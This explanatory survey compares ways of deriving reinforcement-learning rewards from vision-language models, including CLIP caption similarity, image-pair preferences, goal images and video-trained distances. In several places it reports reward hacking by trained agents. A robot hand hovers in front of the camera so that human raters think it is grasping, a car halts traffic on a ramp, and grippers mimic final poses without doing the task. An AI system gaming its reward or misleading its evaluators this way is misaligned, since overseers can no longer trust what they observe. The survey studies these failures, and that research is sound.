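# Reward Models from Vision-Language Feedback on Image Pairs, Compared with Captions, Goal Images and Demonstrations

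## The reward specification problem and the models used to address it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. A reward function returns a number when the agent acts, and training shifts the agent towards behaviour that makes the total large. This method has trained agents to play video games and to control simulated and real robots. Usually a person writes the reward function by hand for each task. Since about 2022, several research groups have instead tried to get it from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large collections of images and text. The user supplies a sentence, picture or video that describes or shows what should happen, and the model estimates how close the agent has come to it.

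### A robot arm and a drawer

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, trained agents on a task called Open Drawer, in which a simulated robot arm has to pull out a drawer. The task comes from Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks that recurs throughout this literature. Time runs in short steps. At each step the world is in some state, which here includes the position of the gripper and how far the drawer stands open. The agent takes an action, a small movement of the arm, and the simulator works out the next state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. After each action the agent receives a reward *r*, and the return is the sum of these rewards with later ones scaled down:

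$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, so opening the drawer sooner gives a higher return. The learning algorithm maximizes only expected return. If touching the handle gives as much reward as opening the drawer, training does not favor pulling the handle.

### Why reward functions are hard to write

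The reward specification problem is the difficulty of specifying a reward function that, when maximised, produces the behaviour a person intended. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward function as misspecified when the policy the agent derives from it does not meet the user's expectations. By this definition, nobody can tell whether a reward function is correct just by reading it, because a user with mistaken beliefs about the agent may write one that looks right but produces the wrong behaviour. The problem has three parts, and fixing one can leave the other two unsolved.

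One part of the problem is stating the goal. This is easy for the drawer task, because the simulator records how far the drawer has moved. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is hard. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is unclear what function of joint angles and pixels would describe a clean table. The goal is also hard to state for folding cloth, even in simulation. Wang and colleagues point out that a hand-written reward would have to track many points on the cloth, and that the relevant points can change from one fold to the next.

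A goal that somebody can state may still give the agent too little to learn from. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated arm 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, the agent did not learn the task. Random movements hardly ever produce a stack, and an agent that never meets a reward has nothing to learn from. The team then added intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping:

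- With 0.25 for grasping the brick, the agent learned to grasp, slowly.
- With a further reward for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but did not get beyond that.
- Only when the reward also rose smoothly as the held brick approached the other one did the agent solve the whole task.

Shaping of this kind takes effort and experimentation, and it usually changes which behaviour earns the most reward. In some of the team's earlier attempts, the arm held on to the brick because stacking it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, the arm flipped the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is much easier to raise by flipping the brick than by stacking it.

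The flipped brick is an example of the remaining part of the problem, which is to state the goal so that maximising it does not produce something unwanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways this goes wrong. The first is negative side effects, which occur because a reward that covers only the task leaves the agent indifferent to everything else. A robot moving a box, for example, may knock over a vase in its way. The second is reward hacking, in which the agent finds a solution that scores well under the reward formula but defeats the intention behind it. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess could collect the reward by closing its eyes.

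*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic simulation in which a learned policy controls the acceleration of an automated car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The other cars have simulated human drivers. The designer wants short commutes, and the reward was the cars' average velocity, which seems equivalent. Small policy networks learned to merge while slowing the highway traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The highway cars, which are far more numerous, then never had to brake, so average velocity rose. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

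Pan and colleagues tried nine such substitute rewards in four environments. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly as the network grew past a certain size. In most cases the substitute and the true reward had been strongly correlated. So a substitute that correlates well with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, or that works with a weak agent, may still fail with a stronger one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) supports this caution with a theoretical result. It calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no policy change that raises the return under one can lower it under the other, and proves that over the set of all policies no non-trivial pair meets this condition. It recommends restricting the available policies or limiting how hard the agent optimises. Researchers were still working on early warning when *SimHack*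 (2026) addressed how to predict, before training starts, when detectable reward hacking will set in.

### Older remedies and what they cost

Hand-written reward code remains the default, but it takes experts time to write. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The resulting few lines of code multiply backward rotation by a sum of other terms, with weights of 0.3 for height, 0.1 for a velocity term and 0.05 for backward sliding. These weights can't be derived from the idea of a backflip. The robot did learn to flip, though the researchers found the motion much less elegant than the one they got from human feedback. More recently, researchers have had large language models write the code, which saves them from writing it by hand but, as Wang and colleagues note, usually requires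 access to the simulator's source code and exact state information.

Human preference labels remove the need to write the reward as a formula. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that agree with these answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The agent trains on the reward model's output while people continue to compare new clips. Because the person only has to recognise good behaviour, the method works for goals that are hard to express as a formula. It also addresses sparse rewards, since the agent gets a reward at every step. The team chose comparisons over scores because people's comparisons were much more consistent.

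Human comparisons were cheaper to collect than their reputation suggests. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Simulated robotics tasks took 700 comparisons each and Atari games 5,500, at three to five seconds per answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing. But somebody has to be present while the agent trains, and each new task requires new labels. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) cite this expense as a reason to look for an alternative in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*.

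Reward hacking can also occur when the reward is learned from human labels. OpenAI reported that a robot hand meant to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators were judging images that misled them about depth, and the researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene as depth cues. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start and then froze the reward model, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to volleys that repeated indefinitely. On the robotics tasks, the team would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips, a limitation relevant to the image-pair method with a vision-language model, which also uses still images.

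In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates the task and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain what the expert did. The user doesn't have to write a reward formula or provide labels, but someone has to be able to do the task. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and very non-human bodies as a case where people cannot. Wang and colleagues say that even when people can demonstrate robot motions, comparing them is easier in most cases.

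### Contrastive and generative models

A vision-language model can stand in for the person who judges. Two types matter here, and they give different kinds of output.

A contrastive model turns images and texts into vectors. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which Radford and colleagues published in 2021. Rocamonde and colleagues describe it as two encoders, one for images and one for text, that map into the same vector space. Training both encoders together on image-caption pairs pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors of other images' captions. The angle between an image vector and a text vector then gives a score for how well the two match. CLIP can score an image of a robot arm against the words "an open drawer", although it was not trained on robot tasks. It cannot answer questions about the image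 or explain the score. Other contrastive models encode video, so they can be used to compare one clip with another.

A generative model, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models, takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can give it two pictures and ask which shows the drawer further open, and can ask it to explain its reasoning before answering. According to Wang and colleagues, their method needs a model that was trained on data varied enough for it to handle unfamiliar scenes and that can compare several images at once. It also needs a task where success is visible in an image or a sequence of images, which depends on the camera view as well as the model, as the example of the hovering robot hand shows.

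The two types also differ in how often it is practical to use them during training. Rocamonde and colleagues pass batches of stored images through CLIP and use the resulting scores directly as rewards. Asking a large generative model about every step would be slow and expensive, as it would be with a human judge, so Wang and colleagues query theirs at intervals and train a small reward model on the answers.

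Replacing the person with a model makes judgements easy to obtain, but the third part of the specification problem remains because the agent now optimises against the model's errors. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) name robustness to optimisation pressure as the first major open question about such rewards in *VLM-RM*, a summary of the CLIP work.

### What the user supplies, and how it becomes a reward

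The methods differ in what the user supplies to specify the task (a caption, a goal image or a demonstration video) and in how the model turns that into a reward (by measuring similarity, giving a score or comparing two images). These two choices are largely independent, as these examples show.

| Method | What the user supplies | How the model turns it into a reward |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Score | Caption | Similarity between the caption and the current image |
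| Goal-image similarity | Picture of the finished task | Similarity between that picture and the current image |
| RoboCLIP | Demonstration video, or a caption | Similarity between it and a video of the agent's attempt |
| VLM Score | Caption | A generative model scores an image from 0 to 1, and a reward model learns to predict the scores |
| RL-VLM-F | Caption | A generative model picks the better of two images, and a reward model learns from the choices |

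In RL-VLM-F, the image-pair method of Wang and colleagues, the user provides one sentence describing the goal, and the agent produces the images as camera views while it trains. CLIP Score requires the same input from the user. *CoRe* (2026) groups the two methods in the same way, noting that similarity scores and preference feedback both need a task description and the agent's images but derive the reward from them differently. Some methods combine these ways of deriving the reward. PrefVLM, a baseline in *CoRe*, first computes similarity scores and then derives preferences between videos from them, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines absolute and relative rewards.

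There is some evidence that the method used to get rewards from a model matters a good deal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues of several ways to get rewards from language models, including embedding similarity, reward code and direct scores. Learning a reward model from the language model's preferences worked best, though the learned rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. The study covered language models, so its findings apply to images only by analogy.

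For images, RL-VLM-F differs from CLIP Score both in comparing images and in using a large generative model instead of a contrastive one. If RL-VLM-F performs better, the reason could be the comparison or simply the better model. VLM Score is a more informative baseline because it keeps the caption and the generative model and changes only the question the model has to answer.

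## Specifying a task by caption: similarity between text and image

A caption is the cheapest task specification a user can supply. To train a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, Rocamonde and colleagues wrote "a humanoid robot kneeling" and gave no labels, demonstrations or reward code. The reward is the cosine of the angle θ between CLIP's vector for the caption, **t**, and its vector for a picture of the current state *s*, **v**(s):

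$$R(s) = \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}(s)}{|\mathbf{t}|\,|\mathbf{v}(s)|}$$

Dividing by the two lengths makes the result depend only on the vectors' directions and keeps it between −1 and 1. CLIP is not retrained for the robot. Mahmoudieh and colleagues had already used CLIP to compute rewards from text for robot manipulation in 2022, but they had to fine-tune the image encoder on a purpose-built dataset.

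CLIP's training gives a first hint of what this number can carry. Take a batch of N images with their captions, and let c<sub>ij</sub> be the cosine between image i and caption j. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the loss for image i as

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/e)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_{ij}/e)}$$

where e is a constant that sharpens or flattens the comparison. A matching loss applies to each caption. The loss is small when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1. Nothing in it requires the cosine to climb steadily while a drawer slides open, and an agent that learns from the cosine depends on just such a climb.

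### One training step

Rocamonde and colleagues keep a standard learning algorithm and change only where the reward comes from. In the humanoid experiments the procedure runs like this:

1. Before training, the program encodes the caption once and keeps the vector.
2. The policy picks an action, such as bending a knee. The program stores the transition (the state, the action and the next state) in a buffer, still without a reward.
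3. When 3,200 transitions have accumulated, CLIP encodes the picture of each state and the program computes its cosine with the caption vector.
4. The transitions move to a second buffer together with their rewards. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), samples from this buffer to update a network that predicts the return, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher predictions.

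A run lasted 10 million steps, with 100 updates for every 100 steps. The robot receives a reward at every step, so one that kneels early in an episode and stays down collects more reward than one that kneels late.

Summing rewards over an episode can also teach a task by accident. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, an episode normally ends when the pole falls. Any reward that is always positive would teach the agent to keep the pole up, because longer episodes accumulate more reward. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this ending rule so that success would depend on what CLIP contributed.

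### Goal-baseline regularisation

The cosine responds to everything in the picture, including the floor and the lighting. As an optional correction, the team adds a second caption that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the vectors of the goal caption, the baseline caption and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through **b** and **g**. The corrected reward is

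$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\,\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\,\bigr\|^2$$

where proj<sub>L</sub> **s** is the point on the line closest to **s**. The setting α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine, because for vectors of length 1 half the squared distance equals one minus the cosine. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. Values in between shrink the image's distance from the line without removing it.

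An example in three dimensions shows the effect. Let **g** = (1, 0, 0) and **b** = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The images **s₁** = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and **s₂** = (0.8, 0, 0.6) both have a cosine of 0.8 with the goal. The point on the line closest to **s₁** is (0.72, 0.56, 0), whose squared distance from **g** is 0.28² + 0.56² = 0.392, so the reward at α = 1 is 1 − 0.196 = 0.804. For **s₂**, the closest point is (0.96, 0.08, 0), the squared distance is 0.008 and the reward is 0.996.

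| Image | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.804 |
| **s₂** = (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.996 |

The first image still looks partly like the baseline scene. The second differs from the goal almost entirely in the third coordinate, where the two captions agree. Full regularisation ignores that coordinate, which improves the reward if the coordinate represents the colour of the floor, but loses information if it represents something the user cares about that neither caption mentions. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tune α, and report that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

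### Results on control tasks and a humanoid robot

In CartPole, the reward peaked with the pole upright, regularisation made little difference, and agents reached 100% success. MountainCar, in which a car must reach a flag on a hilltop, was harder. With the default plain graphics, the reward was highest in roughly the right place but too erratic along the way for the agent to learn the task. After the team added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, the regularised reward followed the slope of the hill, and agents succeeded every time at most values of α. The team's explanation is that CLIP needs pictures that resemble the photographs it was trained on.

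The main experiment used a humanoid in the MuJoCo physics simulator and eight poses, seven of which have no ready-made reward. The captions below were the first the team tried, and no run used regularisation.

| Pose | Caption after "a humanoid robot" | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | seated down, meditating in the lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | standing up | 100% |
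| Arms raised | standing up, with both arms raised | 100% |
| Splits | practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | standing up with hands on hips | 64% |
| One leg | standing up on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | standing up, with its arms crossed | 0% |

For each pose, the team ran four training seeds, and one of the researchers rated 100 episodes from the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least 50 of the episode's 100 steps. Because only the top-scoring checkpoint was rated, the success rates show what the method can achieve more than how reliably it does so.

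Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the robot's feet are round. Hands on hips and crossed arms both look much like ordinary standing, and the team suspects that CLIP could not distinguish the poses. Further work on the captions and settings did not improve the results much. Regularisation did not help with these three tasks, and stronger regularisation made performance worse.

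The scene mattered as much for the humanoid as it had for the car. In the original environment the robot learned to kneel in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%. These changes are easy to make in a simulator, but they add back some of the effort saved by not writing a reward by hand.

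The team then repeated the kneeling task with four CLIP models of increasing size. Success was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest one available to the public, over two seeds. To measure the reward without training an agent, they also used the EPIC distance, which for a task of this kind depends only on the correlation ρ between the CLIP reward and human labels of which states show the goal:

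$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

This distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, but the success rate jumped from 0% to 100%, so the steady improvement in the reward model did not indicate the size at which an agent would learn the task. In preliminary runs with smaller models, Lindner and colleagues also saw behaviour that resembled reward hacking, and it disappeared with larger ones. Pan and colleagues had found more exploitation of the reward as the policy network grew, but they kept the reward fixed, whereas the CLIP experiments increased the size of the reward model.

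### Thresholds and the wording of captions

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about size with a different use of the cosine. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare the picture with the wanted caption and with a fixed set of captions for other goals. They turn the cosines into a probability for the wanted goal,

$$p = \frac{\exp(c_{\text{goal}}/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(c_{l'}/\tau)}$$

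in which τ plays the same part as e did in CLIP's training. The agent receives 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first 1. A feature of the picture that raises the cosine with every caption by the same amount cancels out. In exchange the agent loses the guidance of a gradual reward, and the user has to list other goals that are possible in the same environment.

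Baumli and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone, in a simulated house where the agent finds, lifts and moves objects, and on an emulated Android phone where it opens apps. They used the ground-truth reward only for evaluation. The ground-truth reward rose with the CLIP reward, although a gap remained, and they saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Increasing the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on stored episodes and improved the agents' performance on goals not used in training.

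In the phone tasks, the team also compared caption templates such as "Open [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android". Agents did better with the more descriptive ones, probably because captions on the web describe what a picture shows and seldom give an order. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, also recommend describing the end state, but for a different reason. In one method they tested, a generative model describes the frame and a text encoder compares that description with the goal. When the goal was an action, such as opening a drawer by its handle, the description repeated the goal's words before the robot had done anything, which inflated the score.

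### Rewarding the change since the first image

Another way to remove what is constant in the scene is to subtract the first picture. Cui and colleagues introduced such a reward in 2022 under the name ZeST, and Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with CLIP as a variant of their own method, LAMP:

$$r_i = \bigl(F(s_i) - F(s_0)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(L(x) - L(x_0)\bigr)$$

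F and L are the image and text encoders, s₀ is the first image of the episode, and x₀ is a caption for the reverse action, such as closing a microwave when the task is to open it. The wall behind the microwave cancels out in the first bracket, and the word "microwave" has less influence on the second. The robot arm does not cancel out, because it has also moved. Goal-baseline regularisation, by contrast, uses a second caption but no second image. The reward with both differences is always zero at the start of an episode. It is still used in image editing, where *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) includes a cosine version among its reward options.

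Adeniji and colleagues considered all such rewards too unreliable for training a final policy. They plotted ZeST and the scores of two models trained on video over an expert's episode from a robot benchmark. One of those models, R3M, supplies the main reward in their method, LAMP. All three curves were noisy and did not rise smoothly. LAMP therefore uses the language reward only in pretraining, where it has a weight of 0.1 and a novelty bonus has a weight of 0.9, and then trains on a hand-written task reward. Agents pretrained this way learned faster than agents trained from scratch, and did as well as or better than agents pretrained on novelty alone.

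A control experiment limits how much can be credited to the captions. The team replaced its instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Without a novelty bonus, the snippets worked about as well as relevant instructions on the task of picking up a cup, but with the bonus they worked clearly worse. So in at least one setting, the reward helped the agent explore without conveying the task.

### When similarity and progress come apart

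Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, call similarity rewards fuzzy because they capture the coarse meaning of a scene but get details wrong that the task depends on. When an expert pressed a button from above, the reward tracked only some of the progress. In a door-opening task from Meta-World, an agent trained on such a reward moved the gripper to where it would be after opening the door, which was the easy part of the final picture to reproduce, but never touched the handle. The agent got stuck there and never opened the door during training, so it had no successful example to learn from.

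Their remedy leaves the vision-language model unchanged and adds a small trainable network to each encoder. These networks learn from ranked pairs of images. If image p should score above image n, the loss is

$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\; r(n) - r(p) + \delta\bigr)$$

which is zero once p leads by the margin δ. Images from successful episodes should outrank images from failures, and later images in a successful episode should outrank earlier ones. Before the first success, Fu and colleagues rank images by their closeness to a goal image. A second agent, which learns only from the task's own success signal, takes turns acting within the same episode and helps the first one out of places where it is stuck.

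They tested ten Meta-World tasks with fixed goals and five seeds. They added the similarity reward, with a weight of 0.05, to a success signal that is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. Most runs used LIV, a vision-language model designed for robot control.

| Reward and training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Similarity alone, with or without goal-baseline regularisation | 0% |
| Success signal alone | 37% |
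| Success signal and LIV similarity | 28% |
| Success signal and CLIP similarity | 38% |
| Success signal, LIV similarity and the second agent | 54% |
| FuRL with CLIP | 70% |
| FuRL with LIV | 76% |

With five seeds, the differences among 28%, 37% and 38% are too small to support a conclusion, but there is no sign that raw similarity helped. In drawer opening, success fell from 20% to 0% when LIV similarity was added to the success signal. FuRL's gain is large, but the method also receives a signal when the task is complete, which a caption alone does not provide. Part of the gain comes from the ranking itself, since a variant without the pretrained vectors still beat the success signal alone. No version solved the tasks of picking and placing an object or inserting a peg.

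Two differences may explain why caption similarity scored 0% on ten tasks but produced five perfect humanoid poses. Fu and colleagues attribute the errors to the difference between the model's training pictures and the robot scenes, which fits the earlier findings on textures. The tasks also differ in how much they change the image. Kneeling changes the outline of the whole body, while a gripper holding a handle looks almost the same as one hovering beside it.

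Other errors come from the way the encoders treat language. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took matching pairs of episodes and instructions and made them mismatched by negating the instruction, reversing the episode, swapping the order of two subtasks or removing one. The mismatched pairs still received high similarity scores, even though the team had fine-tuned its models on expert episodes from the same games. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for easy parts of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, and skipped the crucial action, which required good timing.

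In the sparse-reward games that Huang and colleagues used, agents with similarity rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. They argue that undeserved rewards do more harm than missing ones. A missing reward leaves the agent where it would have been without help, whereas an undeserved one overstates its progress and draws it towards states from which it must backtrack. A test with artificial errors of both kinds supported this. Their own reward, BiMI, improved learning. It is all-or-nothing, like the DeepMind method's reward, and adds a term that discourages reliance on a noisy signal.

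### Similarity rewards in 2025 and 2026

In their 2023 CLIP study, Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to remove most of the limitations they had met. In FuRL, Fu and colleagues accepted that larger models would reduce the fuzziness, but thought it unlikely to disappear unless the model is fitted to the task.

Recent work has not settled this, partly because much of it still uses small encoders. *Reward-Zero* adds to the cosine a penalty for looking like the first image of the episode:

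$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\cos(\text{image}, \text{goal text}) - 0.3\,\cos(\text{image}, \text{first image})$$

Zhang and colleagues checked this score on six successful episodes from five simulated tasks, using frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The score rose, as it should, in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames. The last frame always scored higher than the first, but the score rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. It rose steadily for drawer opening but not for peg insertion or cube stacking. The peg is about 7 pixels wide in the image CLIP receives, which the encoder processes in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole peg can disappear into one patch. The team recommends encoders with finer patches for such tasks but did not test them.

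The best alternative, in which a generative model describes each frame, managed 12 of 18 steps, a difference of one. It took about 2 seconds per frame, compared with 5 milliseconds for CLIP. CLIP's speed is a reason to keep using a small encoder, even a noisy one. Zhang and colleagues add the score to a hand-written reward during training, which speeds up learning. They leave training on the language reward alone to future work.

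Two studies outside robotics show that the cosine between images and text varies within a narrow range. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares real and altered captions for the same images across 22,000 pairs. With a small CLIP model, the median cosine was 0.303 for the real captions and 0.294 for the altered ones. The medians are close partly because CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after that limit. *ReCAST* (2026), which uses CLIP scores as rewards for image generators, attributes the narrow range to the fact that such models place image vectors and text vectors in separate regions, so the angles between them vary little. A learning algorithm can rescale the scores, but rescaling enlarges the errors along with the signal.

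None of these three studies compares encoders of different sizes as rewards for an agent. The evidence that stronger encoders help still comes from the 2023 experiments, which found an improvement but did not show that the noise goes away.

### What a caption leaves unsaid

Even with a perfect encoder, the caption would be the only description of the task. Rocamonde and colleagues judged the humanoid by criteria that went well beyond their captions. Kneeling required both knees on the floor, with no loss of balance and no kneeling in the air. Hands on hips did not count if the hands were on the chest. For kneeling, CLIP had learned enough from ordinary pictures to make up for the missing detail. That learning will not be enough when the user wants something unusual, or when the caption refers to a fact outside the picture. For example, one goal in *Reward-Zero* is that the cube is at the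 target position, which an encoder cannot check unless the target is visible.

A reward computed from a single image also does not depend on how the agent reached that state. The arm earns the same final reward whether it eases a drawer open, wrenches it open, or breaks a vase outside the camera's view in the process. The advice to describe end states makes this worse, because a caption that works well with CLIP does not describe how the action is performed.

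The encoders limit how much a longer caption can help. CLIP cuts off text beyond a maximum length. Adding "without touching the vase" relies on negation, which the models of Huang and colleagues handled badly. Those models also rewarded subtasks carried out in the wrong order.

Rocamonde and colleagues expect the risk of a misspecified reward to grow as tasks become more complex, and advise independent monitoring of agents trained this way. For complex tasks, they suggest using a model that can discuss the specification with the user before training, which a contrastive model cannot do.

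## Specifying a task by goal image or demonstration video

Some of what a caption leaves out is easy to show. A photograph of an open drawer records how far it should stand open, and a video of somebody opening it also records how they pulled. The simplest way to get a reward from the photograph is to pass it through an image encoder, do the same with the agent's current camera image, and reward the agent when the two vectors lie close together. Closeness can be the cosine, as with captions, or the negative distance. With φ for the encoder, *s* for the current image and *g* for the goal image, the distance version is

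$$R_{\text{dist}}(s) = -\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(g)\|$$

Both versions compare images with images, so they don't need a text encoder. They also avoid the separation between image vectors and text vectors, which compresses caption scores into a narrow range.

### Goal images against captions

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* that someone usually has to do the task before its result can be photographed as a goal image, which defeats the purpose of having a robot. They therefore tested internet photographs, drawings and text as substitutes for a picture of the robot's own scene. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* also describes goal images and demonstrations as labour-intensive to collect.

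Their main test needed no training of an agent. In the Franka Kitchen benchmark, a simulated arm had carried out tasks such as opening a microwave and turning a burner knob, with random noise in its movements so that some attempts failed. The team ranked the stored camera images by similarity to the goal and counted how many of the top 25 showed the finished task. For picture goals, the score is the cosine form of the team's ZeST reward, which compares changes since the first image. The user supplies a "before" picture and a goal picture in place of the two captions. These are the results with CLIP:

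| Form of the goal | Correct images in the top 25 | Same test, more varied collection |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Internet photograph | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawing | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Text | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Random picks would have scored 11.4% in the middle column, so text did no better than chance on average. Its results varied by task, with 46% on one cabinet door and 0% on both burner knobs. The test also dates from the year before a large CLIP model was used to train a humanoid to kneel from a caption, so it may understate what captions can do. The gap between the rows with pictures is more informative about goal images. Replacing a picture of the same kitchen with one of a different kitchen lowered the score by 30 percentage points, although both showed the same goal.

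CLIP was not always the best encoder. On hand-held videos of people opening doors, boxes and laptops, it got 47% right in the simplest version of the test. ResNet50 and MoCo, two encoders trained on images alone, got about 90%.

Cui and colleagues also used the similarity score as a reward, with internet photographs as goals. The policy learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts and reached 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for a policy that copied the recordings. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because an agent that learns only from recordings cannot seek out images that the encoder scores too highly.

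### A drawer with a cup on top

The main weakness of a goal image is that it contains details that aren't part of the goal, as the drop from same-kitchen pictures to internet photographs suggests. Suppose the user photographs the open drawer while a cup is standing on top of the cabinet. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the encoder reduces every image to two numbers: how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1, and whether a cup stands on top, 0 or 1. Real encoders output hundreds of numbers and mix such facts together.

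The goal photograph is then (1, 1). The robot's own scene starts at (0, 0), with the drawer closed and a cup within reach on the table. The table below gives the distance to the photograph (smaller is better) and the cosine between changes (larger is better).

| Outcome | Distance to the photograph | Cosine, cup in both of the user's pictures | Cosine, cup only in the goal picture |
|---|---|---|---|
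| Drawer open, no cup on top | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Drawer closed, cup on top | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Drawer open, cup on top | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

With the plain distance, the agent gets as much reward for putting a cup on a closed drawer as for opening the drawer. If the cup took up more of the picture and had more weight in the vector, the agent would get more reward for placing the cup than for opening the drawer. The "before" picture fixes this only if the cup was already in place when the user took it.

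If the cup is on the cabinet from the start, the robot's scene begins at (0, 1). Opening the drawer gently leads to (1, 1), at distance 0, and opening it so hard that the cup falls off leads to (1, 0), at distance 1. Including the cup in the photograph is useful here because it discourages knocking the cup off, a side effect that the caption "an open drawer" does not cover. But the photograph would be the same whether or not the user meant the cup to be part of the goal.

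Lighting and background affect the vector in the same way. The agent can't change them, but a mismatch with the goal image makes its progress harder to detect. If different lighting adds a third coordinate that differs from the goal's by 3, opening the drawer (with the cup in place) reduces the distance from √10 ≈ 3.16 to 3, a drop of 0.16 instead of 1.

The robot's pose causes more trouble because the agent controls it. If the goal image shows the open drawer with the arm parked to one side, the reward drops whenever the arm reaches for the handle. If the image includes the arm, the agent can earn part of the reward by copying its pose without opening the drawer. In the FuRL door task, the gripper similarly moved to its final position without touching the handle.

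Cui and colleagues ran into several of these problems. The arm often had to be out of the camera's view because it covered the object and distorted the score, and the same recording of a microwave door gave different score curves from different camera angles. They recommend averaging over several goal images, which reduced the noise. Averaging should also help with the cup, as long as the cup appears in only some of the images. They restrict the method to tasks that visibly change an object's appearance rather than its location.

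### Distances learned from human videos

An encoder trained to recognise objects has no particular reason to place a half-open drawer halfway between closed and open. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained one to do something close to that. Their method, VIP, learns from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday things. It needs no captions and no record of the people's movements. It takes a stretch of video, treats the last frame as the goal, and trains the encoder so that a frame's distance *d* from the goal reflects how many steps remain. For consecutive frames *o* and *o′* before the goal, the target is

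$$d(o) = 1 + \gamma\, d(o')$$

With γ = 0.9, the last frame has distance 0, and the three frames before it, counting backward, have distances 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The reward for a step is how much it reduces the distance to the goal image. The hope is that distances learned from video of human hands will also work for robot arms.

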